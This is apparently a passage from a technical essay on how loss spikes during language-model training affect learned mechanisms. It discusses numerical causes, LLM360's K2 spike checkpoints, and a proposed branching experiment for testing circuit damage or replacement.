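The fall from 61% to 23% shows how a spike with a numerical cause can change a network's abilities. The spike would not have happened in exact arithmetic, but the oversized update moved the weights, and making later calculations exact would not undo that change. For example, an induction head works only if a head in an earlier layer writes information in a form it can use. One large update can break this match, and the network then has to relearn it.

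Barron and colleagues did not examine their networks' internals, so we don't know which computation the spike damaged. But they measured accuracy on pairs held out of training, so the spike must have harmed the network's general method and not just its memory of the training pairs.

A numerical fault can also raise the loss while leaving the model's learned mechanisms intact. In the late divergences that Chen and colleagues studied, rounding in the output layer became severe as the logits grew. Researchers could check for lasting damage by recomputing the logits of a checkpoint from such a run in fp32, with its weights unchanged. If the loss dropped back to normal, the earlier layers would still be working and only the final calculation would be at fault. If it stayed high, the rounding errors would have done lasting damage to the weights.

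Slingshots probably don't happen in large pretraining runs. Liu and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter language model and found that about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero. Many were predictable parts of templates, such as "org" in "example.org". But the other tokens still produce normal gradients, which should keep Adam's averages from shrinking to almost nothing. Calculating the loss in 64-bit instead of 32-bit precision did not reduce logit growth in this model. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 498 with 64-bit precision and 183 with 32-bit. Barron and colleagues also say the extreme confidence in their experiments is uncommon in large-scale training.

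### The same steps with and without a spike

Researchers need a version of the same large model that didn't spike to find out what a spike does to it. LLM360, an open-model project, has published something close to this for its 65-billion-parameter model K2. According to *LLM360 K2*, the team let training continue after each of its two major spikes before returning to an earlier checkpoint, so that others could study what happened.

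LLM360's *K2 Loss Spike 2* (2024), the page for the second set of checkpoints, reports that the first spike came after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints. The team restarted from checkpoint 160, and a second spike began at checkpoint 186 and lasted about 8 checkpoints. For every checkpoint from a spike, LLM360 also uploaded the normal checkpoint from the same point in training. LLM360's *K2 Spike 1* (2024) lists ten checkpoints for the first spike, from 160 to 178. The team numbered 360 checkpoints in a run of 1.4 trillion tokens, so they should be a little under 4 billion tokens apart. At that spacing, the first spike lasted roughly 130 billion tokens, much longer than the "few steps" mentioned in the K2 report.

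LLM360 tested these checkpoints on its usual benchmarks. The studies described earlier of attention heads and features in larger models used others, such as Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. The standard induction-head test would be a fairly easy way to start on the K2 pairs, since it needs only repeated random text and no further training.

The K2 pairs could show how a severe spike affects a model while the spike lasts. They are less useful for the more common case, in which the loss recovers within a few steps and training continues, because the K2 team abandoned both spiked branches. Each spiked branch also has only one normal branch for comparison, and even two normal branches may come to differ.

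A decisive experiment would start from a checkpoint saved shortly before a spike, including the optimizer's state, and train several branches on the same batches in the same order. Only some of the branches should spike. This sometimes happens by chance, as when one of six K2-Horizon attempts got past step 199,538. Otherwise, researchers could limit the size of the updates in some branches for a few steps around the spike and change nothing else. They would then measure the same circuits in every branch before the spike, at its peak, just after the loss recovers, and many thousands of steps later.

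Suppose, in an invented example, that a head in layer 12 attends to the correct earlier name 80% of the time before the spike. Long afterwards, it does so 78% to 83% of the time in the branches that did not spike. If the figure is also about 80% in the spiked branches, the spike had no lasting effect on this head. If it is 5%, and no other head copies names, the spike destroyed the mechanism. If it is 5% but a head in layer 15 now attends to the correct name 80% of the time, the spike led the model to replace one mechanism with another, and the loss might be the same in all the branches. The researchers could confirm this by removing the layer 15 head, which should make the spiked branches much worse at predicting repeated names but have little effect on the others.

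To show that spikes help, researchers would have to find that a new mechanism forms earlier or works better in the spiked branches, and does so for several different spikes. The two unusual Pythia runs would be an easy place to test this because their models are small, their checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart, and van der Wal and colleagues have published the exact training data for each seed.
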